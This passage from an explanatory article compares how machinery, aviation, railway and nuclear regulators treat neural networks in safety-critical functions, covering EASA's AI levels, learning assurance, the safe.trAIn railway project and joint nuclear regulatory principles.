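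Some other certificates do not assign a SIL or a PL. In March 2025, the accident insurer for the German construction industry gave the EDGE AI camera from LUIS, a German camera maker, a German mark for tested safety. The insurer certified it under its own test principles for construction machines. LUIS's *The world's first safe AI camera* presents another of the company's products, which distinguishes people from other obstacles and warns the driver of a collision but leaves the braking to the driver.

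Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute, have built a person detector called PROTECT that resembles the one above the illustrative machine. It slows a robot when a person comes near but lets the robot run at full speed beside an automated vehicle. The researchers added conventional motion detection without AI to catch people who are partly hidden or who look unlike those in the network's training data, for example because they wear protective gear.

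Motion detection can be a good second channel because it doesn't depend on what a person looks like. But it loses track of anyone who stops moving, so the robot would have to stay slow until something shows that the person has left. In a white paper, Fraunhofer IKS describes technical and legislative challenges that still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments.

### Aviation

The Machinery Regulation leaves out aircraft, which have their own law and their own regulator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, grades AI by how much of the decision it takes over from people:

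| Level | Role of the AI | Illustrative example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Assists a person | A network marks the runway in a camera picture, and the pilot lands the aircraft |
| 2 | Works with a person as a team | A network proposes a new route and carries it out under the pilot's supervision |
| 3 | Decides and acts largely by itself | A network lands the aircraft without a pilot |

EASA's main guidance, a concept paper whose second issue appeared in 2024, covers only Levels 1 and 2. A network that stopped a machine before anyone could intervene would be closest to Level 3.

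The pilot's presence changes how reliable the network must be. On large aeroplanes, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, whereas one that mainly adds to the crew's workload and reduces safety margins may happen up to once in 100,000. If the network marks the wrong strip of ground as the runway, the looser limit may apply, but only if the pilot really does check the other instruments and notices the error. If the same network steers the aircraft down in fog with nothing to check it, the strict limit applies, and the permitted failure rate is 10,000 times lower.

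For the network itself, EASA asks for "learning assurance", which replaces the parts of software assurance that depend on readable code. Developers first define the operating domain in measurable terms, such as distance, weather and light. They specify the data they need and check that it is complete and representative of that domain. After training, they verify how the network performs on data kept out of training, and how stable its output is when the input changes slightly. They then convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its output. EASA also asks for explanations, both for the engineers who investigate a failure and for the pilot who must decide whether to trust an output.

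Like the acceptance criteria in TR 5469, these steps don't by themselves give a failure rate. The lack of one matters less at Level 1, where a pilot is in charge, than it would in a function with a SIL.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's outline of the task, links the work to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, opened for three months of consultation. The proposal contains a general framework for Levels 1 and 2, including AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual fields of aviation. The obligation to follow the AI Act is looser for aviation than for machinery, because the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements "into account" in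 new aviation rules but to ensure that the machinery rules reflect them.

Manufacturers also need a detailed process to follow. EUROCAE and SAE, the European and US aerospace standards organisations, have been writing one together, ED-324/ARP6983. It was still a draft when EASA published its first proposal, and it concentrates on networks that finish learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes AI that has learned from AI that is still learning.

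### Railways

EN 50128, the 2011 European standard for railway software, listed AI for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4. At SIL 1, this is stricter than IEC 61508. Its successor, EN 50716, renamed the entry to cover machine learning, and the 2026 draft amendment would add guidance only for uses that are not safety-critical.

Railways can take this position because conventional signalling already keeps trains apart. Electrical circuits in the track or counters that register passing axles show whether a section of line is occupied, and the signalling lets a train in only if the section is clear. None of this requires image recognition. But signalling doesn't detect a fallen tree or a person on the track, so on most lines the driver looks out for them. Driverless metros, which have run since the 1980s, instead keep people off the track with fences, tunnels and, on many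 lines, platform-edge doors.

Enclosing a whole regional railway in this way would be far too expensive, so a driverless regional train needs something that detects obstacles from a long way off. A train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and braking at 0.8 metres per second squared needs about 480 metres to stop. In an image 1,080 pixels high that covers 20 degrees vertically, an adult at that distance is about 11 pixels tall. A longer lens covering only 5 degrees would enlarge the person to 44 pixels, but the track might be out of view on a bend.

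The German research project safe.trAIn studied from 2022 to 2024 how a company could make the safety case for a driverless regional train that uses AI. Siemens led the project, and the German economics ministry funded it. Siemens researchers published one of its methods in 2024. Developers list the known weaknesses of trained networks, such as unrepresentative data or sensitivity to small disturbances. They turn each weakness into checkable requirements and collect evidence that it is absent or small enough. The project also covered repeating the safety assessment each time developers retrain a network.

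The project gave railways a structure for the argument and a worked example, which assessors had lacked. But a list of weaknesses can be incomplete, and evidence that each known weakness is small doesn't by itself establish a failure rate. For a function at SIL 4, that evidence falls far short of the target. It might be easier to defend the more modest claim that the train detects obstacles at least as well as a human driver. This claim applies the GAMAB principle and requires good data on how often drivers fail to see obstacles in time.

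### Nuclear power

The reactor trip is the function in a nuclear power station most similar to the vessel's shutdown valve. Sensors measure quantities such as neutron flux, coolant pressure and temperature, and if enough readings pass fixed limits, the protection system releases the control rods. In many reactors, magnets hold the rods up, and the rods fall into the core when the magnets lose power. A neural network could hardly improve on comparing readings with fixed limits, so supporters of neural networks mostly propose them for other jobs, such as analysing inspection images or predicting when a pump will need repair.

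The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles in September 2024 as *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend that developers manage an AI system according to how serious the consequences of its failure would be and how autonomously it operates. They expect existing nuclear standards to be hard to apply to AI, and recommend keeping to established safety engineering in the meantime. The paper is advisory and neither approves nor formally bans neural networks in protection systems. A trip function would rank high on both consequence and autonomy, so a neural network performing one would be among the last uses anyone could expect regulators to approve.

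The nuclear industry was cautious about ordinary software too. Sizewell B, a British reactor that started up in 1995, has a computer-based primary protection system. Its designers added a secondary protection system that uses no computers, so the plant doesn't rely on software alone for the most important trips. A neural network would presumably need at least the same kind of backup, and the backup would then account for most of the risk reduction in the safety calculation.

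The Machinery Regulation also does not apply to machinery made specially for a nuclear installation if complying with it could undermine nuclear safety.

### The sectors compared

| Sector | What is kept out | What is admitted | Evidence required | What does the job without a network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machinery | Changes a machine makes to its own rules, if they could create a hazard | Networks in safety functions, after outside assessment | The notified body's judgement; AI-specific rules due by August 2028 | Often a scanner, light beams or a fence; sometimes nothing |
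| Aviation | No rules yet for AI at Level 3 | Assistance and teamwork, under rules still in preparation | Learning assurance, explanations and human factors | The pilot, often with conventional instruments |
| Railways | The software standard advises against AI in safety functions | Uses that are not safety-critical | No agreed method; safe.trAIn offers a safety-case approach | Signalling for other trains; the driver for obstacles |
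| Nuclear power | No general ban, but a trip function would face the strictest scrutiny | Mainly support tasks with limited consequences | A case in proportion to the consequences and the autonomy | Simple comparisons with fixed limits |

The last column explains much of the difference. Nuclear regulators lose almost nothing by keeping networks out of the trip function, because comparing a measurement with a limit works better. Machine builders can often use a scanner instead of a network, but not where people and pallets pass equally close to a moving arm. Of the four sectors, machinery has the law that comes closest to allowing a network full authority.

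A nuclear regulator examines one plant at a time and can keep asking for more evidence, but machinery law has to cover thousands of different products from companies that may each sell only a few, and no official visits every factory before the machine starts. The EU therefore wrote a general permission and left the difficult judgement to notified bodies. The law may prove less permissive than it looks, because a notified body can refuse the certificate if it sees no way to confirm the miss rate.

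The size of a possible accident has the same effect. The arm can kill one or two people, an airliner or a train can kill hundreds, and a reactor accident can force a whole region to evacuate. But railways show that neither accident size nor the lack of a conventional device determines whether regulators accept a network. No simple device detects a person on an open line, yet the standard advises against networks. As long as a driver sits in the cab, doing without a network mainly costs the railway the driver's wages. Whether to allow one becomes an urgent question only when an operator wants to remove the driver, or when someone shows that a network watching the line alongside the driver would prevent collisions that drivers now fail to avoid.
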